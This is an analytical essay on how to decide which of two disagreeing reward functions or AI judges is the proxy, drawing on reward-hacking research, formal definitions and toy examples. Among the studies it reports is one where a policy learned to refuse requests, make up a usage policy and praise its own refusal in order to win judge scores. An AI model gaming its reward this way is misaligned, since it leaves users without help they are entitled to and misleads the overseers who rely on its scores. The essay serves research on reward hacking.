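# Which of two reward functions is the proxy: the asymmetry problem

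## Two scoring functions that disagree, and the question of which is the proxy

Developers of AI systems often guide training with a scoring function, a rule that gives a number to each output or way of behaving. A developer who has two scoring functions usually calls one the proxy, because it stands in for the other, and treats the other as the reference for judging results. The asymmetry problem is the question of what justifies assigning the roles this way, rather than the reverse, when the two functions disagree.

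*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which such a disagreement developed during training. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a second language model, gpt-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or unmet. Training increased the weighted fraction of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the team also collected the current model's answers to a separate set of medical prompts, HealthBench-Hard, and had both gpt-4o-mini and claude-sonnet-4-6 grade them. Claude-sonnet-4-6 is a stronger model from a different developer and costs about 20 times as much to run.

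Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the costly judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The decline was larger in a parallel run on science questions, where the costly judge's score peaked near step 200 and had lost 21.5 points by step 600. Yang and colleagues call the cheap judge the proxy and the costly judge "gold", and describe the later part of training as reward hacking.

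### Policies, optimization and the base policy

A policy is the behaviour that a developer trains or selects. For a language model, this is how the model answers, which can be thought of as a probability for every possible answer to every prompt. $J_f(\pi)$ is the average score that a function $f$ gives to the outputs of a policy $\pi$. Optimizing $f$ means searching for policies with a higher $J_f$. In reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues used, the model produces several answers, the scoring function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling is a cruder method that draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. The base policy is the policy before any optimization, and it is the starting point for every comparison.

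Developers commonly use two kinds of scoring function with language models, reward models and AI judges. They train a reward model on preference data, typically people's choices between two answers, to score new answers. An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer, and often a rubric, and returns a grade. Developers use both largely because careful human grading is slow. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives "How helpful is this response?" and "How factually accurate is this claim?" as examples of questions that people have to check things to answer. The company therefore trains a reward model to predict people's verdicts and optimizes the predictions.

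When a developer optimizes one function, the other function's score can suffer in two ways that are easy to confuse. A shortfall means the score ends up below its own best, while a fall below the start means it ends up below the base policy's score. The medical run shows a shortfall of at least three points, because the costly judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 after reaching at least 31.2% at one checkpoint. The shortfall reflects badly on the last few hundred steps, but it is a fall below the start only if the score dropped below what Qwen3-8B scored before training.

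### Goodhart's law and the usual definition of reward hacking

The general warning about all this is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put numbers on it for reward models. They optimized policies against one reward model, the proxy, and tracked the score from a larger one, which they called gold. For best-of-*n* sampling the gold score followed the curve

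$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the initial one (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy, and the initial policy scores zero. The curve climbs until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then turns down. If the fit holds far enough out, it crosses zero again at $d = \alpha/\beta$, and from there on the gold score is below the start.

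Reward hacking is the name for the harmful version of this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward function in a way that leads to poor performance according to the true reward function (although their formal definition treats the two functions alike). *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the idea to a single training update. An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

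$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi),$$

where $R$ is the reward used in training and $R^*$ is the intended one. The wording has barely moved since 2022: *RubricArmor* (2026), from October, still has an imperfect proxy going up and "the true objective" going down.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that this definition is too broad. If someone optimizes the exact negative of the true reward, the true reward goes down, but nobody would call this proxy hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. They therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations that the base policy visits, and they count optimizing it as hacking only when this leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence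 the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The two are correlated in ordinary driving but stop being correlated when a policy heavily optimizes speed.

All of these definitions label one of the two functions "true" or "intended" before the analysis starts. Someone whose two AI judges disagree can't apply either label without already assuming which judge is the proxy.

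### Why do without the word "true"

Nobody observes the true objective. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for what developers actually want and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and define the proxy gap as $r^* - \tilde r$. They describe $r^*$ as unobserved, so no one can compute the gap for even one answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise. It also describes the true reward as unobservable, so a developer who sees the score has no direct way to separate it into those three parts.

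Although $r^*$ may exist even if no one observes it, a developer who has to say which of two judges is the proxy can't compare them with $r^*$ to see which is closer. Laidlaw and colleagues can compute the true reward in the traffic simulator exactly, but that is because they stipulated it. City planners who also cared about noise or fuel would have stipulated a different reward.

In published experiments, "gold" usually refers to another model. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and used the large one to measure the damage. Calling the large model's output the ground truth is harmless within the experiment,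 because the team defined it that way. Outside the experiment, the name overstates what the set-up provides, a caveat that *The Veto Variable* (2026) attaches to any inference from these results to deployed systems.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges on its grades, trained policies on the smaller judges, and then graded the policies with gpt-oss-120b. Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. Policies trained on those judges reached the top training score of 9 in most cases while their gold scores collapsed, which is the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Other small judges had learned to reason before scoring, and policies trained on them improved on both scores. By the usual definition, with gpt-oss-120b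 as the true reward, training succeeded for this second group.

When the team read the answers, they found that one policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy forbidding that exact request, and add a note praising the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. gpt-oss-120b kept rewarding the trick even after they rewrote its instructions to catch it. The same policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.1. If gpt-oss-120b's score were the true reward, this would be an excellent policy. Liu and colleagues call its outputs adversarial, which seems plainly right, but in doing so they replaced the gold judge with their own reading as the reference.

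Some teams are more careful with the label. Yang and colleagues say outright that their gold judge "is not ground truth", so they rely on the direction of the gap between the judges over time and don't interpret its size. They argue that a constant bias in either judge would shift a curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They admit that this argument doesn't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes, so they also examined which criteria the cheap judge over-credited and how the answers had changed, and found template-like shortcuts.

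Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single gold judge with a panel of three frontier models from different developers. They described the panel as a stronger reference, again not as ground truth. It agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. When the team trained a model on a strong judge's scores, the panel's scores stayed close to them, so the comparison showed little hacking. Yet strong judges grading without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one, which cast doubt on the panel's own verdict.

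Putting people back in place of the models would not end the regress, because even human preferences can fail to measure what we really care about. OpenAI's post acknowledges this issue but sets it aside.

### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

The last reason for avoiding "true" is more fundamental and more contestable. People may have no single determinate set of values that a scoring function could represent accurately.

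Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, the final essay of a sequence on AI systems that learn human values, distinguishes two ways of understanding Goodhart's law. In Absolute Goodhart, people have fixed True Values, and a learned proxy approximates them. Optimizing the proxy tends to drive the world into states that score well by the proxy but not by the True Values. Since no learned proxy will match the True Values exactly, trying to learn them looks doomed. In Relative Goodhart, there are only different ways of inferring what a person values, with no True Values to compare them against, and optimization drives their results apart.

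Steiner's case for the second picture is that people are physical systems, and that a physical system doesn't come with its preferences written on it. To extract any, an observer has to choose how to model the person. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a later post, he repeats that this is "a theory-laden act of inference", which depends on choices such as what to do when somebody says different things at different times. (Which choice to make should depend, he thinks, on how people want to be modelled.)

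Suppose a viewer tells a streaming service that she wants documentaries but watches quiz shows every night. A scoring function built from her survey answers will rank the same evening's recommendations differently from one built from her viewing history. Both functions are inferences about her. On the Absolute picture, at least one of them is wrong about what she values, whereas on the Relative picture both may be serviceable models of her, and there is nothing to study beyond their disagreement.

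Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this partial support. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they plan, and observing the behaviour cannot uniquely separate the two. The viewer might love quiz shows and choose well, or love documentaries and give in when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot distinguish the true decomposition from others that would lead to seriously bad choices on her behalf. Distinguishing them requires normative assumptions that her behaviour doesn't supply. But they do refer to a true decomposition, so their result concerns what the evidence can settle, whereas Steiner doubts that there is anything for it to settle.

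Other work questions the fixed target for different reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with the system, so a scoring function that captures those preferences on one day may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences.

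The fact that values are hard to infer doesn't show that there are none, and Steiner himself grants that the Absolute picture handles the easy cases well. In one such case, an example Skalse and colleagues use, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Every sensible account of what the designers wanted implies the same verdict, and we lose nothing by calling that verdict true. In hard cases, sensible accounts imply different verdicts. But the asymmetry problem doesn't depend on whether a true objective exists. Even if one does, a developer with two judges has not observed it, and neither judge is that objective.

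### What makes one of them the proxy?

Let $f$ and $g$ be the two functions and $\pi_0$ the base policy. A developer optimizes $f$, starting from $\pi_0$, and gets a policy $\pi_f$. The score under $f$ has gone up, $J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi_0)$, but $J_g(\pi_f)$ is below the best score any available policy gets under $g$. If she has only $f$, $g$ and this divergence, what makes $f$ the proxy and $g$ the reference?

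In the medical run, a developer who takes the costly judge as the reference should keep the model from around step 240 and discard the later training, whereas one who takes the cheap judge as the reference should keep the final model.

An answer has to offer a ground, that is, a fact about the functions or their use which justifies the assignment without claiming that either function is the true objective. Published experiments already lean on several. Yang and colleagues trained on one judge because it was cheap and trusted the other because it was stronger, whereas for Gao and colleagues the small reward models were proxies because they had learned from the large one's labels. The candidates are these:

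- The scores themselves might single out one function as the proxy, with no further information about either.
- One function might be a product of the other, as a reward model is when it learns from another model's labels.
- The proxy might be whichever function the developer optimizes, and the reference whichever one she keeps back for checking.
- The proxy might be the function that costs less to run.
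- The reference might be the function whose verdicts the designers endorse when the two conflict.
- The reference might be the function that better predicts later outcomes, such as whether patients who followed the medical advice got well.

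## Testing whether the scores alone pick out the proxy

Suppose a developer can optimize either of two scoring functions and score any policy with both, but knows nothing else about them, including who built them, what they cost to run or whether anybody endorses them. She can't tell from the scores alone which function is the proxy. She may find one real difference between the functions, but it is easy to mistake that difference for a sign of which one is the proxy.

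### Hackable pairs

The formal definition that Skalse and colleagues give mentions neither a proxy nor a true reward. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ form a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot gets 1 point under $R_1$ for cleaning the attic and nothing for any other room, while $R_2$ gives 1 point each for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both functions. Cleaning only the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a hackable pair.

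The definition is symmetric, so if $R_1$ is hackable with respect to $R_2$, then $R_2$ is hackable with respect to $R_1$. Swapping the names of the two policies turns the condition into $J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$, which is the original condition with $R_1$ and $R_2$ exchanged.

Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry "counter-intuitive", because they set out to study a proxy and a true reward, and they look for a way to break it. Their first idea is to count only sequences of policies along which the proxy's score rises, as it should in training. This gives back the same definition, because every hackable pair contains a harmful sequence whichever function is labeled the proxy. If $R_1$ is the proxy, the two-step sequence from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises $R_1$ and lowers $R_2$. If $R_2$ is the proxy, the sequence from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises $R_2$ and lowers $R_1$.

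Their other idea is to look only at policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. This fails because of a more general theorem. If the set of policies includes all the random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is easiest to follow when policies can be mixed freely. Two unhackable, non-constant functions must share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every score between worst and best on both functions. Any other policy therefore ties with some mixture on $R_1$ and some mixture on $R_2$. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one function and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So each policy must tie with the same mixture on both functions, which means both functions order the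 policies identically.

A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, so such mixtures are always available. Almost any two AI judges that aren't copies of each other will form a hackable pair, so a developer who finds that hers do learns only that they differ.

Skalse and colleagues concede that the symmetry makes their definition too strict. A complex behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward is much less worrying than one with a high proxy score and a low true reward, because optimizing the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change in the process. They suggest weighting each sequence of policies by how likely optimization is to encounter it. This weighting would make the measure asymmetric, but only because someone has already specified which function is being optimized.

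### Why shortfalls come in pairs

Let $\pi_f$ be the best policy under $f$ and $\pi_g$ the best policy under $g$. The two shortfalls are

$$s_g = J_g(\pi_g) - J_g(\pi_f), \qquad s_f = J_f(\pi_f) - J_f(\pi_g).$$

Neither shortfall can be negative. If each function has a unique best policy, the shortfalls are either both zero or both positive. To prove this, suppose $s_g = 0$. Then $\pi_f$ scores as high under $g$ as $\pi_g$ does. Since $g$ has only one best policy, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_g$ are the same policy, so $s_f = 0$ too. The same argument with $f$ and $g$ exchanged shows that $s_f = 0$ implies $s_g = 0$.

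*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a reward function misspecified if its best policy scores lower under the ground-truth reward than the ground truth's own best policy does. If each reward function has a unique best policy, the ground truth also counts as misspecified when the two rewards swap roles. This doesn't matter for the paper, which stipulates which reward is the ground truth, but it means the definition can't be used to work out which of two rewards is the proxy.

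The proof rests on two assumptions that can fail. One is that each reward function has a unique optimal policy. In the cleaning example, any policy that includes the attic gets the full point from $R_1$. Optimizing $R_1$ may therefore leave the bedroom and kitchen dirty, with $R_2$ at 1 out of 3, but optimizing $R_2$ cleans all three rooms and also maximizes $R_1$, so only $R_2$ can fall short. AI judges that use few grades also produce ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives two answers to the same query identical rewards, because a judge with fewer ties distinguishes more answers.

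This one-sided shortfall shows that one function is coarser than the other where the difference matters. Skalse and colleagues define a related asymmetric case, "simplification", in which one function removes some of the other's distinctions and changes nothing else. The coarser function is not necessarily the proxy. A doctor's verdict of safe or unsafe is far coarser than a word count, but hardly anyone would take the word count as the reference.

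The other assumption is that optimization finds the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in a small simulated world where a robot waters tomatoes. Policies trained directly on the true reward reached 8.54. Policies trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the situations the base policy visits, reached 9.17 on the same true reward. A developer who estimated the shortfall from those two runs would have got a negative number.

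### Four answers, two functions

A small example separates what is symmetric from what isn't. A model can give four answers to a question, and functions A and B score them as follows:

| Answer | Base-policy probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.49 | 8 | 8 |
| y | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| z | 0.01 | 7 | 10 |

Under the base policy, the correlation between A and B is about 0.98, because w and x make up 98% of the answers and the functions agree exactly on both. Optimizing A produces a policy that always answers y, which scores 10 on A and 2 on B. Optimizing B produces a policy that always answers z, which scores 10 on B and 7 on A. The shortfalls, 8 points on B and 3 points on A, are both positive.

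We can't tell which reward function is the worse guide from the sizes of the shortfalls, because they depend on units. Optimizing A leaves B 8 points short, and optimizing B leaves A only 3 points short. But if the developer reports A out of 100 instead of out of 10, A's shortfall becomes 30. Real scores have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy gained 163 points between steps 320 and 460 on the rating of the reward model that trained it, and lost 301 points on the gold rating. The paper warns against comparing heights across ratings that it fitted separately, so these figures don't establish that the loss was larger than the gain.

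Rescaling both functions doesn't remove the problem. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) rescale each function so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, then measure how far the true reward ends below its peak as optimization of the proxy increases. On that scale, the shortfalls in the example are 0.8 for B and 0.3 for A. Adding a fifth answer that the base policy never gives, with a score of 0 from A and −90 from B, widens B's range from 10 to 100 points and shrinks its shortfall to 0.08, well below A's. Dividing by the spread of scores under the base policy would avoid this, but the comparison would then depend on which base policy the developer chose.

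Karwowski and colleagues also measure how different two reward functions are, and this measure is symmetric too. They treat each function as a vector of scores, remove the part that no policy can affect, and take the angle between the results. The angle is zero exactly when the functions put all policies in the same order. For A and B, the part to remove is each function's mean over the four answers, and the angle is about 62 degrees.

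In their experiments, they drew two reward functions at random from the same distribution, called one the true reward, and built a series of proxies by blending it with growing proportions of the other, so that the last proxy was the second draw itself. Across many small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. For the last proxy in each series, the choice of which function to call the true reward, and therefore which function's drop to study, was arbitrary.

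### Falling below the start

Whether a score falls below its starting value doesn't depend on the reward function's units. The test, $J_g(\pi_f) < J_g(\pi_0)$, compares two scores from the same function, so multiplying $g$ by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the result.

The base policy averages 4.09 on A and 4.04 on B. B falls to 2 when the developer optimizes A, but A rises to 7 when she optimizes B.

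Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking picks up exactly this difference. In symbols, the correlation that it requires between the proxy $f$ and the true reward $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{f - J_f(\pi_0)}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{g - J_g(\pi_0)}{\sigma_g}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. Exchanging $f$ and $g$ leaves the product unchanged, so this condition can't separate them. The threshold, $J_g(\pi) < J_g(\pi_0)$ for a policy $\pi$ that is optimal under the proxy, isn't symmetric. With A as the proxy and B as the true reward, A is hackable. With the roles reversed, B passes.

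A high correlation gives no warning of which direction is the dangerous one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward after optimization:

$$\frac{J_g(\pi) - J_g(\pi_0)}{\sigma_g} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_f(\pi) - J_f(\pi_0)}{\sigma_f} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Always answering y and always answering z both give $\chi^2 = 99$, because the base policy gives each answer a probability of 0.01. The bound then guarantees that B is at least about 1.4 when the developer optimizes A, and that A is at least about 1.6 when she optimizes B. These guarantees are almost identical, but the actual scores are 2 and 7.

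Nor does light optimization reveal it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study optimization with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on moving away from the base policy, so a smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimization. They show that ideal optimization of $f$ changes the average of $g$ by

$$\Delta(f, g) = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; \frac{e^{f/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{f/\lambda}]}\right).$$

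When $\lambda$ is large, $e^{f/\lambda}$ is close to $1 + f/\lambda$, and the change is close to $\operatorname{Cov}(f,g)/\lambda$. Covariance is symmetric, so at first each function's score gains the same amount from optimizing the other. In the four-answer example the formula gives these averages:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | B after optimizing A | A after optimizing B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 4.04 | 4.09 |
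| 10 | 5.52 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 7.23 | 7.87 |
| 0.5 | 4.84 | 7.47 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 7.02 |

As $\lambda$ falls to 1, both columns rise, because optimization is mostly moving probability from w to x, which both functions reward. Only after that point, y takes over in one run and z in the other. A developer who stopped at $\lambda = 10$ would have had no basis for choosing between the functions.

### Why one-way harm does not make A the proxy

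The scores alone don't show that A is the proxy, even though A appears to be the function that gets hacked. The evidence that optimizing A does harm is B's score for y, and the evidence that optimizing B does no harm is A's score for z. Both findings use the function that wasn't optimized as the reference, and the developer doesn't yet have a reason to do that.

Suppose the question is medical. The same scores could arise in two ways. In one, y is a confident falsehood that A overrates and B scores correctly, so the developer should distrust A. In the other, y is a short, correct instruction to stop taking a drug. Optimizing A has then found the best answer available, and B's score wrongly drops to 2 because B is biased towards long answers.

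She can use the one-way harm to work out which mistake is worse. If she optimizes A and should have trusted B, she ends up with 2, which is worse than leaving the model alone. If she optimizes B and should have trusted A, she ends up with 7, which is still a large improvement. So if she has no idea which function to believe, B is the safer one to train on, and always answering x, which scores 8 on both, has a better worst case than either. This is useful advice about risk, but it doesn't settle which function she should trust on y. It also fits poorly with ordinary usage, because people tend to call whatever they train on the proxy, and she would end up calling B the proxy because A is the hackable one.

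### The two-way test

One-way harm is still worth knowing about, and a developer can find it only by running the experiment in both directions. The two-way test goes like this:

1. Choose a base policy, an optimization method, and separate prompts for training and for scoring.
2. Score the base policy with both functions.
3. Optimize $f$ from the base policy. Then go back to the base policy and optimize $g$ with the same method. Compare the runs at equal distances from the base policy, for example at equal Kullback–Leibler divergence. Equal values of $\lambda$ won't do, because $\lambda$ is in the units of whichever function drives the run.
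4. Save several checkpoints from each run and repeat both runs with different random seeds.
5. Score every saved policy with both functions, using the same prompts, instructions and length limits throughout.
6. For each function, compare its scores with its own score for the base policy and with the best score that any policy in the test got from it. Don't subtract one function's scores from the other's.

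For the four answers the result is:

| Policy | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 4.09 | 4.04 |
| After optimizing A | 10 | 2 |
| After optimizing B | 7 | 10 |

If neither function's score falls below its starting value when she optimizes the other, she can optimize either one as far as the run went without undoing the progress on the other. If both fall, each function looks like a hacked proxy when judged by the other. If only one falls, she is in the position just described.

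The same layout works for any number of reward functions. *Habitats* (2026), which deals with agents whose objectives evolve, calls it a cross-fitness matrix, where entry $(i, j)$ is the average return of policy $i$ under reward function $j$. Its policies train on discounted rewards, which count later rewards for less, but the matrix sums rewards without discounting. The diagonal therefore needs care, because a policy can be the best available under the discounted version of its own reward but not under the undiscounted version.

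Step 4 uses several checkpoints because a single one can mislead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares a policy trained with a purpose-trained reward model against one trained with an off-the-shelf model. The first policy had the higher gold rating at step 450 (577 to 414) but the lower one at step 460 (502 to 542).

The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues can estimate the results in both directions without any training, using one batch of scored answers from the base policy. However, it describes ideal optimization, which best-of-*n* sampling came close to in their experiments but two standard reinforcement learning methods did not. It also doesn't account for answers missing from the batch. In the example, a batch of 100 answers has about a 37% chance of not including y, in which case the estimate would show no harm from optimizing A.

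### Reward models that took turns

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built reward models that were as similar as possible. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, all fine-tuned on the same data for that task.

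The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The team then used each model for best-of-*n* sampling and had the other models score its picks. Each model scored its own picks higher than the others did, and models from a different pretraining run scored them significantly lower. The gap remained in larger models. On two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning also reduced the models' agreement about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was small.

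Nobody could tell from the scores which of these 25 models is the proxy. Whichever model is used to pick outputs gives them scores that look inflated compared with the others' scores, and using a different model to pick changes which one looks inflated. Eisenstein and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), which used two reward models trained on non-overlapping parts of the same preference data. The policy was trained with one model and evaluated with the other, and a gap opened between their scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. Presumably a similar gap would have opened in the other direction if the team had swapped the two models. However, the curves in *Helping or Herding?* average over many pairs of models, so they don't show whether some particular pair had harm in only one direction.

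The experiment also shows a limit of the two-way test. When the team trained policies for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% with three of the five reward models in one group, and with the group's combined score. The models had all learned to overrate the same features. If a developer ran the two-way test on two of them, both scores could rise in both runs, and the test would not reveal the shared error. An evaluator with different training can help. PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, detected more hacking than a larger T5 model fine-tuned on that data.

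### Recent experiments with AI judges

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains a policy on each of two AI judges and then scores both policies with both judges. Experiments usually optimize for one reward function and evaluate with another, without swapping their roles. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trains policies with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and uses the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) includes a check in which one reward model guides the choice of words and another scores the output, to make sure that the gains aren't specific to one model. Such designs can show one function's score diverging from another's, but a developer also needs to know what happens when a policy is trained on the evaluator.

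Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) come closest to a two-way test with AI judges in *Judging the Judges*. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions five times, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. Then gpt-4o-mini, one of the five judges, graded all the resulting policies on HealthBench prompts. The scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. These scores fill in one column of the table, but the main comparison has no matching column for, say, DeepSeek-V3.1, another of the five judges.

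When gpt-4o-mini graded responses to a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained on its grades scored 0.296, slightly below the policies trained on grades from Gemini-2.5-flash-lite (0.310) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.317). If gpt-4o-mini were a single scoring function and training had fully optimized it, the policy trained on it would have scored at least as high as the others. But the training prompts and rubrics came from a different dataset, and a language model with a different rubric is in effect a different scoring function. The two-way test therefore has to keep the rubric and instructions fixed, as well as the model.

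The length limit matters just as much. On the same subset, the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, probably because the limit cut its answers off. This comparison capped answers at 1,024 tokens (roughly 4,000 characters), and 97% of that policy's answers hit the cap. In the main comparison, which had a cap of 8,192 tokens and more prompts, all five trained policies beat the untrained model.

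Laidlaw and colleagues came close to running the reverse direction. In four of their five environments, they trained policies on the true reward as well as on the proxy, but their comparison includes only the true reward these policies earned, not their proxy scores. The fifth environment was a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train on the true reward there because they had found that the large model could also be hacked with enough optimization.

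## Checking whether one function was made from the other

A developer who can't tell from the scores which function is the proxy can look at where the two functions came from. If $f$ is a cut-down or learned version of $g$, it seems natural to call $f$ the proxy and $g$ the reference, without claiming that $g$ is the true objective. But $f$ can be a version of $g$ in several senses. It may draw fewer distinctions, count fewer features, contain added noise, or come from training on $g$'s labels.

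### Fewer distinctions

In the formal definition that Skalse and colleagues give, $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ over a set of policies if, for every $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set,

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi'),$$

and at least one pair of policies ties under $R_2$ but not under $R_1$. So $R_2$ may turn a ranking into a tie, but it may not reverse a ranking or break a tie.

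The cleaning robot shows that simplification is a stricter condition than unhackability. Suppose the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, and a reward function lists the points for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order. Someone who wants to simplify [1, 1, 1] might drop the kitchen and use [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable, because to score higher on [1, 1, 1] the robot must clean more rooms in total, and the kitchen accounts for at most one of them, so its score on [1, 1, 0] can't go down. Yet neither function simplifies the other, because each breaks a tie in the other. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen score the same under [1, 1, 1] but not under [1, 1, 0]. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning both the attic and the kitchen score the same under [1, 1, 0] but not under [1, 1, 1].

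Smoothing over small differences works better. [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it merges some scores and reverses no ranking. But if the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the relation fails, because the detailed function then ranks the kitchen alone (3) above the attic and bedroom together (2.5), and [1, 1, 1] reverses that ranking.

Over any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues show that simplifications have no such guarantee. When the set includes all stochastic policies, no non-trivial simplifications exist, because the theorem that rules out non-trivial unhackable pairs also applies to simplifications.

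For example, suppose one function marks exam answers from 0 to 100, and another passes any answer that gets at least 60. For single answers, pass/fail is a simplification of the marks. Now compare a model that always writes 59-mark answers with one that writes a 60-mark answer half the time and a 0-mark answer the other half. The first model has the higher average mark, 59 against 30, but it never passes, while the second passes half the time. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are a hackable pair when used to rank policies.

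The shortfall is still one-sided, because the highest-marked answers also pass, while a policy with the best pass rate may write only 60-mark answers.

Being a simplification of the marks doesn't make pass/fail the proxy, because simplification depends only on how the two sets of scores compare, not on which function came first. The examiner may have started with marks and rounded them to pass/fail. Or a safety team may have started with a pass/fail rule, and an engineer may have added partial marks later to reward partial progress during training. In the second case, the marks are the derived function, and most people would call them the proxy, even though pass/fail is the simplification.

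### Fewer features

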